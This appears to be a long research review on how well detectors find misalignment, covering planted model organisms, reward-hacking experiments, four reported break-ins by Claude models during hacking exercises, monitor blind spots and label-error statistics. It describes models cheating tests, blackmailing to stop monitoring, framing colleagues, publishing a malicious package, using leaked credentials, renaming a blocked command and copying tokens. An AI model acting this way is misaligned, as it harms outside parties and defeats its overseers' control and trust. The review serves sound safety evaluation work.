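The submarine quirk was consistently harder to read, at the same behaviour rate, when a language model generated all the training data than when the data was adapted from existing conversations. Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training method was easiest to detect. The oracles did much better on some Italian-food models than on others when they could compare each one with a reference model, but about equally well on all of them without that comparison. Developers who have a clean earlier version of a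 model could therefore reach different conclusions from those who don't about which planted models are hard to read.

### Mixing in unrelated data

Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but mixing did not reliably hide the quirks in the new models. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, adding an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the oracles' success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

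The two results may be compatible, because the researchers held different things constant. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents about the false fact fixed and accepted that the model might believe it less. Szablewski and colleagues trained each mixed model until its quirk was as strong as in the other models. To plant the baking quirk in OLMo with DPO, they needed 13,504 examples for the mixed model, about half of them unrelated to the quirk, but only 2,688 for the unmixed one. The mixed model was therefore trained on about two and a half times as many examples of the quirk, which could cancel the benefit of dilution.

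The studies also differed in the amount of training. The OLMo models that learned the baking quirk from documents were trained on only about 1,000 to 1,400 examples each. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 false-fact documents in their mixing experiments and found that traces became weaker with fewer examples. Some of the traces in earlier models may therefore come from training them much longer than a mild quirk requires.

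### Planting inside ordinary training

Planting a behaviour in a separate fine-tuning stage is a poor imitation of how a developer would accidentally produce a misbehaving model. An unwanted habit would probably come from a small part of the training data or from a side effect of the rewards, and it would develop while the model was learning many other things. In a model organism, the planted behaviour is usually trained last and is nearly all that the model learns in the final stage.

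Integrated DPO is more realistic. In OLMo's post-training, the quirk examples made up less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs of answers, and the model learned the quirk alongside its general behaviour rather than in a separate later stage. The method needs the original training data, which few developers publish, and far more computing power than a short fine-tuning run.

The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, a cheaper method. Each student model was built on the base model its teacher didn't use, and learned from the quirky teacher's answers on relevant subjects. The students matched their teachers' behaviour rates fairly closely. The oracles' average success rates were as follows.

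| Models | Success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All models trained directly | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of directly trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained by DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the training data makes ordinary model organisms easier to read. A student never sees those data and learns instead from answers in which the quirk appears within the teacher's normal writing style. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers have not isolated which features of the data matter. When teachers were merely instructed to show a quirk, their students were often easy to read, so distillation alone does not always hide a behaviour. Those students also showed the quirk more often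 in other subjects, which may have made it easier to detect.

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with oracles and steering for every quirk, but with the logit lens the integrated Italian-food model was not unusually hard to read. In a summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers say that integrated training does not fully solve the problem of realism, because they still wrote the quirk examples on purpose and changed only one stage of training. They expect a quirk from an earlier stage to be even harder to detect. Integrated training was a weaker imitation of real training for Gemma, because its developers had already finished post-training and the researchers had to add another DPO stage themselves.

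### Damaged models

The evidence so far suggests that artificial cases make the tools look better than they are, but fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse. *How to train your model organism*, by Wang and colleagues, argues that a sound model organism must show the planted behaviour when it should and not otherwise, remain about as capable as the original model, and produce natural-looking answers and activations.

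They measured capability with a test of general knowledge and a test of conversation. To check whether written reasoning looked natural, they had a language model guess whether solutions to maths problems came from the model organism or the original. If it is right only half the time, it can't tell the two apart. To check the activations, they translated them into words using the method of Minder and colleagues and counted how many of the words were relevant to the planted behaviour. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully reported how well the models could still hold a conversation.

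Some released models did badly on these tests. Eighty models from a collection called Pando had learned to use a hidden rule to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Their conversation scores averaged 86% of the original model's, and their natural reasoning scores only 47%. One of them gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Two baking models from the Lottery collection showed the quirk equally often, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself.

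*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* applies similar checks to AuditBench and other released models, including tests of whether they still follow instructions. One reader of the post replied that most of the models were still about as good at being assistants as before, and that the bigger problem for hard auditing tests was that their quirks were too easy to notice. Damaged abilities and obvious quirks can both occur, sometimes in the same collection, and they distort the results in opposite directions.

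Conspicuous traces make a tool look better than it is, while damage to the model may make the logit lens look worse. In the 19 Lottery models that Wang and colleagues checked with it, the logit lens tended to reveal the quirk more clearly when the model had better kept its general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), conversational ability (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). One plausible reason is that the logit lens uses the model's own final step for turning activations into words, which may work less well if fine-tuning has disturbed the rest of the network.

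Nineteen models with three different quirks are not much evidence, since part of the correlation could reflect which quirk each model had. The Pando models are a better comparison because Wang and colleagues retrained each one with DPO to follow the same hidden rule. The logit lens tended to become more useful for finding the rule in the models that recovered most of their general knowledge and conversational ability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this too is only a correlation and doesn't show that repairing a model makes it easier to interpret.

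Results from their own models were more mixed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing more aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). Among the models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). More natural models are therefore not consistently easier or harder to read.

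The damage also complicates the advice about unrelated data. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary chats made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. After training on one public dataset, for example, the models used bulleted lists in 11% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The medical models' activations had shown almost no traces of the biases even without the chats, so there was little for the extra data to remove. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chats without a specific reason.

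They prefer to use DPO and then move the fine-tuned model part of the way back towards the original by averaging the two sets of weights:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_fine-tuned

The model is fully fine-tuned at q = 1 and is the original at q = 0. In one model with the age bias, the biased answers were as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but accuracy on medical questions had begun to recover, so some of the lost accuracy was evidently unnecessary for planting the bias. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' standard.

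But likeness to the original model is only a stand-in for realism. A model that went wrong during ordinary training might have changed in many other ways too, so its reasoning might no longer resemble that of an earlier version. Wang and colleagues warn that optimising for their measures could produce models that score well without being realistic.

### What a detection score measures

When a tool finds a planted behaviour in 60% of a set of models, that figure depends on the tool, the behaviour, the base model and the training method. It may also depend on which layer the researchers examined and whether they had a clean model for comparison. Matching the behaviour rates removes one source of variation, but the Lottery results show that large differences remain.

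Adding more behaviours to a test doesn't solve this problem if the researchers plant them all in the same way. Suppose that a tool's success rate varies between training methods with a standard deviation of m, and between behaviours planted by the same method with a standard deviation of b. If researchers test n behaviours with each of k methods, using different behaviours each time, the standard error of the average success rate is roughly

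√(m²/k + b²/(n × k))

If m is 15 percentage points and b is 20 (both invented values), a test of 50 behaviours planted by one method has a standard error of about 15 points. Testing ten behaviours from each of five methods also takes 50 models, but the standard error falls to about 7 points. That lower figure assumes that the chosen methods are a fair sample of the methods that matter. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks include several training methods, base models and kinds of data, and report how strong each behaviour is. They also recommend against treating any single model's result as meaningful.

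Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by building planted models that are harder to audit than any real one, so that a tool that passes the test should also work on real models. In the discussion of *Three Types of Model Organism*, one contributor describes this as having good reason to believe that the artificial problem is strictly harder than the real case. The results suggest that difficulty depends on the tool and is not a fixed property of the model, which weakens this argument. Integrated training made quirks harder to read with activation oracles, but not always with the logit lens. A damaged model may also be artificially hard for one tool to audit, and success on it may not carry over to an undamaged model.

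Most of this evidence comes from small models. The Lottery models had about one billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies deploy, and their quirks were harmless. A preference for Italian food doesn't require a model to plan or conceal anything. Detection rates for dangerous behaviour in larger models might be either more or less sensitive to the training method. The experiments also included no model whose quirk arose without being planted. They show that the planting method can change a detection rate severalfold, but not which method, if any, gives the rate a developer would see with natural misalignment.

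## Misaligned behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers have mostly tested detectors on planted misalignment, but developers also need to find misalignment that arises without anyone intending it. A developer who relies on the published tests is making an inference:

1. The detector finds planted misalignment.
2. Natural misalignment has the same internal signs.
3. Therefore the detector will find natural misalignment.

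Researchers can test the first premise directly, and results so far vary by model. Probes did almost perfectly on Anthropic's sleeper agents and much worse on other teams' backdoored models. The second premise is harder to test because developers rarely have natural cases with reliable labels. It requires only that planted and natural misalignment share the signal the detector responds to, and that this signal is strong enough in the natural case to cross the threshold. The premise is false if the signal is a by-product of planting, like the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

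### Why planted cases might carry over

Hubinger and colleagues used planted cases because a skilled deceiver would go unnoticed. Africa and Mani add that natural cases are hard to control. If a model that misbehaves also differs from a well-behaved one in size and training data, nobody can tell which difference a detector has found. These are good reasons to study planted cases, but not evidence that the second premise is true.

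A more direct argument is that fine-tuning works with concepts a model already has. The original training text includes descriptions of liars and saboteurs, so the easiest way for a model to learn to misbehave may be to draw on what it learned about such characters. If natural misalignment draws on the same concepts, a detector could recognise both planted and natural misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites two findings that fit this argument. The first concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly in many other ways. Researchers found that features in the activations resembling a misaligned character control this effect. The second is that beliefs planted with synthetic documents often have internal representations similar to those of real knowledge.

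Researchers could also approach natural cases gradually, using the scale Hubinger and colleagues proposed. They would build a detector on directly trained misbehaviour, then test it on models whose misbehaviour owed less and less to direct training. If it kept working at each step, they could reasonably expect it to work at the next. Africa and Mani's flattering models are a small step in this direction. The training examples showed the model confirming users' correct answers to maths problems, and the researchers tested whether it would also confirm wrong ones. They did not directly train the models to confirm wrong answers, but they chose the examples to produce that behaviour.

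But Africa and Mani's main result suggests that misalignment shouldn't be treated as one thing. They applied seven kinds of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related inputs, to 108 model organisms. It usually reduced reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require) and emergent misalignment, but it usually made flattery worse. Depending on the method, flattery decreased in only 12–42% of runs. The experiment tested training, but the same problem applies to detectors, because a developer who doesn't know what kind of misalignment a new model has can't know which planted cases resemble it.

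### Misbehaviour learned from cheating

The closest laboratory case to natural misalignment comes from reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with tests that could be cheated. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success and leaves it to work out how. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

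Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by copying the expected answers into its code. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

The researchers then gave the models opportunities for different kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, the model learns that a new system will soon monitor AI models' internal activity for misalignment, and it has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping this. In another, the model is a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. An automated auditor also tested the models in about a hundred other situations. The models that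 had learned to cheat behaved considerably worse than those that had not.

The spread from cheating to blackmail was natural in the sense that nobody trained the models to blackmail anyone, but much of the rest was arranged. The system prompt gave the models hints about the cheats, as it had in the original study, and the tests could not be passed honestly. A developer might accidentally leave a few faulty tests in a large training set, but is unlikely to break all of them and explain how to cheat. The later scenarios also gave the models a motive and an opportunity.

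Changing the conditions had large effects:

| Training | Cheats on the tests | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that can be cheated | Yes | Yes |
| The same tasks, with a prompt saying that cheating is acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Repaired tasks | No | Little |
| Documents approving of cheating, then tasks that can be cheated | Yes | More than without the documents |

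The second row suggests that cheating leads to wider misbehaviour only when the model associates it with being bad. However, another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found that the permission made no measurable difference on the models it tested. The last row is more troubling for work with planted beliefs. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably. By the usual behavioural checks, the researchers had planted the belief. Yet after learning to cheat, models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen them.

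Planted documents did influence later learning when they created a new association. Models that had read documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views adopted those views once they learned to cheat. The documents failed when they had to override an existing association. A planted belief can therefore look like a natural one in conversation and still have different effects on what the model learns next. This weakens the case for assuming that planted and natural beliefs have the same activations, though it doesn't show that the activations differ.

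Jose and Stastny judged all their models by behaviour, and the findings they report from the original study are also behavioural, so neither shows whether an internal detector would have caught the change. The models in the table would be a good test for a detector built on planted cases, which should flag the models in the first row and clear those in the second and third. If it also flagged the models that cheated with permission, it would probably be detecting cheating rather than the wider misalignment.

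### Four break-ins during tests

The best-documented natural cases are four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

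In the most serious incident, which Anthropic describes in detail, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It took more than a thousand actions to get an account, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of them probably security companies' scanners. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

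Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its target shut down, but stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to abandon the task, and then broke into a third party's machine.

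These are natural cases, because Anthropic did not train the models to do any of this. Anthropic looked for a cause in the training of Mythos 5 and found no single cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated, but this became less common as training went on. Anthropic had also trained a version with additional exercises in respecting boundaries. It released the version without these exercises, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers the decision a mistake.

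### Whether the models believed it was a simulation

Nobody disputes that the models entered systems without the owners' agreement, and the logs record which systems. Whether the models were misaligned is a further judgement, and Anthropic changed its mind about it. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning, and that it should not have relied only on their stated beliefs.

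The July view had some merit. An AI model that believes it is in a simulated hacking exercise, and hacks the simulated targets, is doing what it was told. The prompts supported that belief by stating that there was no internet access, and many of the models' training tasks had been simulations. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits.

Anthropic's main evidence against this view is that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real network when it had nothing at stake. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said this following only about 1% of its actions. Its answers to questions also changed suspiciously when it was told the operators would not read them, with admissions of possible harm rising from 13% to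 27% of answers.

The researchers also edited the transcript to make the network look more real, then restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these runs, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

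This experiment is better evidence of recklessness than of dishonesty. A model that goes ahead just as often after writing that its target may be real is reckless, whatever it believes. But it may have been sincere when it called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The edited runs also began in the middle of a long transcript, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already started.

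Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour. But when researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of runs in which it interacted with the company's system fell from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions involved only reading. A false belief about permission probably explains much of what the model did, but it almost never checked whether that belief was true.

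A developer building a set of test cases could therefore label all four incidents as positive for unauthorised access and perhaps for recklessness, but not for deliberate deception. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, charts incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it overreached, instead of using yes-or-no labels. This captures differences in severity, but METR defines overreach as how far the agent *knowingly* exceeded the user's intentions, so the rating still depends on what the model believed.

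Anthropic repeated the incidents under controlled conditions, in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These results don't settle the matter, because in every harmful run the model had said, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake.

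### Internal measurements of the incidents

Anthropic also examined the models' activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary text, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real, although the model had not written this. The template lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was calling the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%).

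These readings suggest that the model had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and some of its output may only summarise the text the model is writing. For example, it described the model as "building a justification for continuing" when the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated.

There was a partial control for the internal research model. Researchers asked it whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 of 300 answers, the model said no and then continued anyway, and the autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of those. It gave no reliable sign in answers where the model stopped, but the model said no and then stopped in only 15 answers. If the true rate were the same in both groups, a sample of 15 would contain no such sign about half the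 time, so the contrast is weak evidence.

Anthropic also used these readings, with other evidence, to judge how misaligned the models were, so its judgement is not an independent label for testing the same tools. Polygraph studies that use confessions as labels have a similar problem.

Another internal measurement worked better, though its task was easier. Anthropic ran the probe classifiers that normally stop users from getting help with cyberattacks, and each flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three main incidents. Many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was still doing the exercise it had been given. The classifiers detect hacking whether or not it is permitted. They could therefore have stopped the incidents, but they can't distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one in a hacking test.

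Catching all four incidents would be only weak evidence that a detector works. Even if the incidents were a random sample of such events, the detector's true sensitivity could still be as low as about 40%. They are also not a random sample, since they all came from exercises built by one company.

### Incidents that nobody notices

A natural case enters the record only if somebody finds it, much as an offence becomes a label only after an arrest. In its first search, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July 2026. The search had missed a group of transcripts. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

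Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but a search that begins with web addresses won't find a model that quietly does poor work on a safety project. The search also relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other versions of itself.

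Monitors also detect some incidents much more reliably than others. Anthropic tested whether a monitor reading the transcripts afterwards would have caught the incidents. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. For the internal research model, detection depended on the model itself noticing and mentioning the harm. A record compiled by such monitors would include too few models that justify their actions convincingly, just as arrest records include too few people who are good at avoiding the police. If an internal detector caught those models, its correct detections would be counted as false alarms.

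Different organisations also find different incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separately mentions one that isn't among the four, which the UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests of Mythos 5. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, and it still took unauthorised actions.

Milder misconduct in everyday use is even harder for outsiders to study. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) gives examples from documents that developers publish with new models. Mythos 5 got around a block on the `git` command by giving the command another name, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job. The companies found these cases by monitoring their own internal traffic, which independent researchers can't see. For many models with public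 weights, nobody does such monitoring.

As a substitute, Lim and Neo cut off a real coding session partway and have an AI auditor play the user from there. In one scenario, the model's own password fails while a colleague's password is in a nearby file. A judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and no model stated outright in any of the 900 audits that it was being tested. Researchers could record open models' activations while using this method. However, the researchers still arrange the temptation, and the behaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of audits, depending mainly on the scenario, so these figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

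### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on four narrower claims, about experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion only if they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason.

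One possible shared reason is that models can tell when someone is testing them. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers realise, and that its measures of this are imperfect. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass this year's tests just as an earlier model passed last year's, and both results would be wrong. Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the break-ins.

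In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this evidence for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

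The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so an outsider who counted only published incidents would probably overestimate how much the monitoring catches. But the reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

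METR will have much better access for its investigation of the four break-ins. Anthropic has agreed to let it interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it may find cases that Anthropic's own searches missed.

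## How label errors limit the accuracy that can be claimed

Undetected offences and break-ins get the wrong label. If researchers know roughly how common these errors are, they can work out how much the errors change a measured AUC.

### The best score that imperfect labels allow

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derive the basic result. Let a be the share of labelled positives that are truly negative, and b the share of labelled negatives that are truly positive. With rearrest as the label, a is the share of rearrested people who didn't reoffend, and b is the share of people not rearrested who did reoffend. Assume also that the errors are unrelated to the score, so that reoffenders whom the police miss have the same spread of scores as those they catch, and wrongly arrested people score like other people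 who didn't reoffend.

The AUC compares a random labelled positive with a random labelled negative. With imperfect labels, there are four possibilities:

| The labelled positive is truly | The labelled negative is truly | How often | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | (1 − a)(1 − b) | true AUC |
| Positive | Positive | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Negative | Negative | a(1 − b) | ½ |
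| Negative | Positive | ab | 1 − true AUC |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting 0.5 gives

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that prisons release 1,000 people and 600 of them reoffend. The police arrest 60% of the reoffenders and mistakenly arrest 5% of the other 400.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
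| Arrested | 360 | 20 | 380 |
| Not arrested | 240 | 380 | 620 |

Then a is 20/380, or 0.05, and b is 240/620, or 0.39, so the factor 1 − a − b is 0.56. A perfect predictor of offending would have a measured AUC of only 0.78, and one with a true AUC of 0.75 would have a measured AUC of 0.64. If a study with these labels reported 0.85, the formula would give an impossible true AUC of 1.12. Either chance raised the measured AUC, or the estimates of a and b are wrong, or the label errors are related to the score.

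The factor is the same for every predictor, so whichever predictor ranks arrests better also ranks offending better. Menon and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore choose between predictors without knowing a or b. But the factor also shrinks the gap between two predictors, so with a factor of 0.56 a study needs roughly three times as many people to detect the same true difference.

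Plain accuracy doesn't have this property. In the example, a predictor that flags everyone is right about offending 60% of the time, and one that flags nobody is right 40% of the time. When they are checked against arrests, their accuracies are 38% and 62%, so the worse predictor appears better.

The values of a and b also depend on how common offending is. If only 100 of the 1,000 people reoffended, and the police arrested reoffenders and innocent people at the same rates as before, they would arrest 60 reoffenders and 45 innocent people. Then a would be 0.43 and b only 0.04. A perfect predictor would score 0.76, about the same as before, but wrongful arrests would now account for most of the shortfall from 1.

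The same formula applies to planted behaviour. Six of the 13 AuditBench models that Kane and colleagues checked did not clearly show their planted behaviour. If those six really lacked it, *a* would be 0.46 in a test that used all 13 as positives and truly clean models as negatives. A perfect detector would then score 0.77.

### Errors that depend on the score

The formula assumes that the police catch high-scoring and low-scoring offenders equally often. Suppose instead that half of the reoffenders and half of the others are impulsive. The police catch 80% of the impulsive reoffenders and 40% of the careful ones, so they still arrest 360 of the 600 reoffenders. They also still arrest 5% of the people who don't reoffend, impulsive or not.

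| | Impulsive | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 250 | 130 | 380 |
| Not arrested | 250 | 370 | 620 |

Impulsivity is unrelated to offending in this example, so its true AUC is 0.5. But 66% of the arrested people are impulsive, compared with 40% of the others, so its AUC measured against arrests is 0.63. Label errors can therefore inflate a score as well as lower it. In principle, a brain measure could have reached an AUC of this size among the New Mexico men even if it were related only to getting caught and not to offending.

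For the same reason, a rise in AUC from adding a brain measure to age and psychopathy scores is weak evidence that the measure helps predict reoffending. In the example, a perfect predictor of reoffending has a measured AUC of only 0.78. If it also ranks the impulsive reoffenders above the careful ones, its measured AUC rises to 0.86, even though it is no better at predicting who reoffends.

Adding a predictor can even make a risk score less accurate. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) imagine two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to get the same record there, so that person has probably offended less and will probably offend less in future. But the heavier policing also makes another arrest more likely. If neighbourhood is added as a predictor,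 a model trained on arrests will therefore give this person the higher score when the lower one would be correct.

The impulsive and careful people show the same pattern. Among those who were not arrested, 49% of the careful people had reoffended but only 24% of the impulsive ones, because the police usually catch impulsive offenders. If everyone keeps the same habits, the careful people in this group are about twice as likely to offend again. But the impulsive ones are slightly more likely to be arrested (23% against 22%), so a model trained on arrests would rank them as riskier.

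Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving a predictor out of a model generally improves predictions of the true outcome, measured by mean squared error, if that predictor is related to the recorded label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Both relationships are assessed with the model's other predictors held fixed. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, adding a predictor generally helps.

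They tried this on records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county, but had to simulate the offending because nobody had observed it. A better test came from health care, where they had both labels. Hospitals wanted to find patients with complex needs and used future medical costs as a proxy. A model with 150 predictors, including past costs and demographic details, found fewer high-need patients than a model with 128 predictors of current health. This was true however many patients the hospitals had room for. (The data were synthetic records designed to resemble the real ones.)

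With arrest records alone, researchers in brain studies can test only how a brain measure relates to arrest. To check the other half of the condition, how the measure relates to offending, they need true outcomes for at least some of the people or a good argument about that relationship.

### Accurate labels on the wrong cases

Planted cases can have nearly perfect labels, with a and b close to zero. The measured AUC is then right for the cases in the test, but those may be easier than the cases that matter. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A test that separates very ill patients from healthy volunteers may do much worse among people who come to a clinic with mild symptoms, some of whom have a different illness.

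*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory study in which trained police officers tried to identify people who had taken drugs. For every drug given at more than one dose, the officers did worse at the lower dose. The researchers nevertheless highlighted results from doses three and six times the usual prescription level. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of examples of a single bad behaviour may be easier to detect than a model with a weaker form of that behaviour.

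*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined how study design affected the reported accuracy of medical tests in 218 evaluations. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that an ill person tests positive divided by the odds that a person without the illness does. Studies that compared a group of ill people with a separate control group gave odds ratios 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of ordinary clinical patients. A test that correctly classifies 80% of clinical patients with the illness and 80% of those without it has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 corresponds to correctly classifying about 87% of each group.

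Most tests of AI detectors use the weaker design, in which model organisms are the ill group and clean models are the controls. The factor of three is an average for medical tests, so it could be smaller or much larger for AI detectors. Lijmer and colleagues also found odds ratios 2.2 times as high in studies that confirmed positive and negative results by different methods. Polygraph field studies that rely on confessions have a similar fault.

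A simple model shows why a high AUC on planted cases is not reassuring. Suppose that clean models' scores follow a bell curve, and that misaligned models' scores follow the same curve shifted upwards by d standard deviations. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose also that the signal is three times as strong in planted cases as in natural ones:

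| | Planted (d = 3) | Natural (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Share caught when 1% of clean models set off an alarm | 75% | 9% |

Every label in this example is correct. The AUC falls noticeably, but sensitivity, the share of cases caught, falls much more. This fits the medical evidence. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found that design flaws generally affected sensitivity more than the false positive rate.

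### Counting independent cases

Thousands of transcripts from a single misaligned model amount to one case when the question is whether a detector works on other models.

If a detector misses a share m of all behaviours, its chance of finding n independent ones without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect record can't rule out at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

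For 14 behaviours, m is 0.19, so someone who finds all 14 could still be using a method that misses almost a fifth of behaviours. When n is large, m is close to 3/n.

No tool came close to a perfect record on *AuditBench*, but if one had, the conclusion would depend greatly on what counts as a case:

| What counts as one case | Number of cases | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation | 896 | 0.3% |
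| A model | 56 | 5% |
| A behaviour | 14 | 19% |

The results suggest that the bottom row is nearer the truth. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 investigations but the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If every investigation independently had the average 35.5% chance of success, 60 successes out of 64 would be practically impossible. The researchers also used six of the 14 behaviours to develop their tools, so only eight were new to the tools, and a perfect record on eight can't rule out a miss rate of 31%.

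Results for the same behaviour are related but not identical, so the effective number of cases is usually somewhere in between. A standard approximation is

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of results per group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With 896 investigations in groups of 64 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 28, and a perfect record can't rule out a miss rate of 10%.

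Some AI evaluations already account for the fact that runs on the same task aren't independent. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families of related tasks. Those intervals cover variation between tasks but not between models, since every draw includes the same 16 models.

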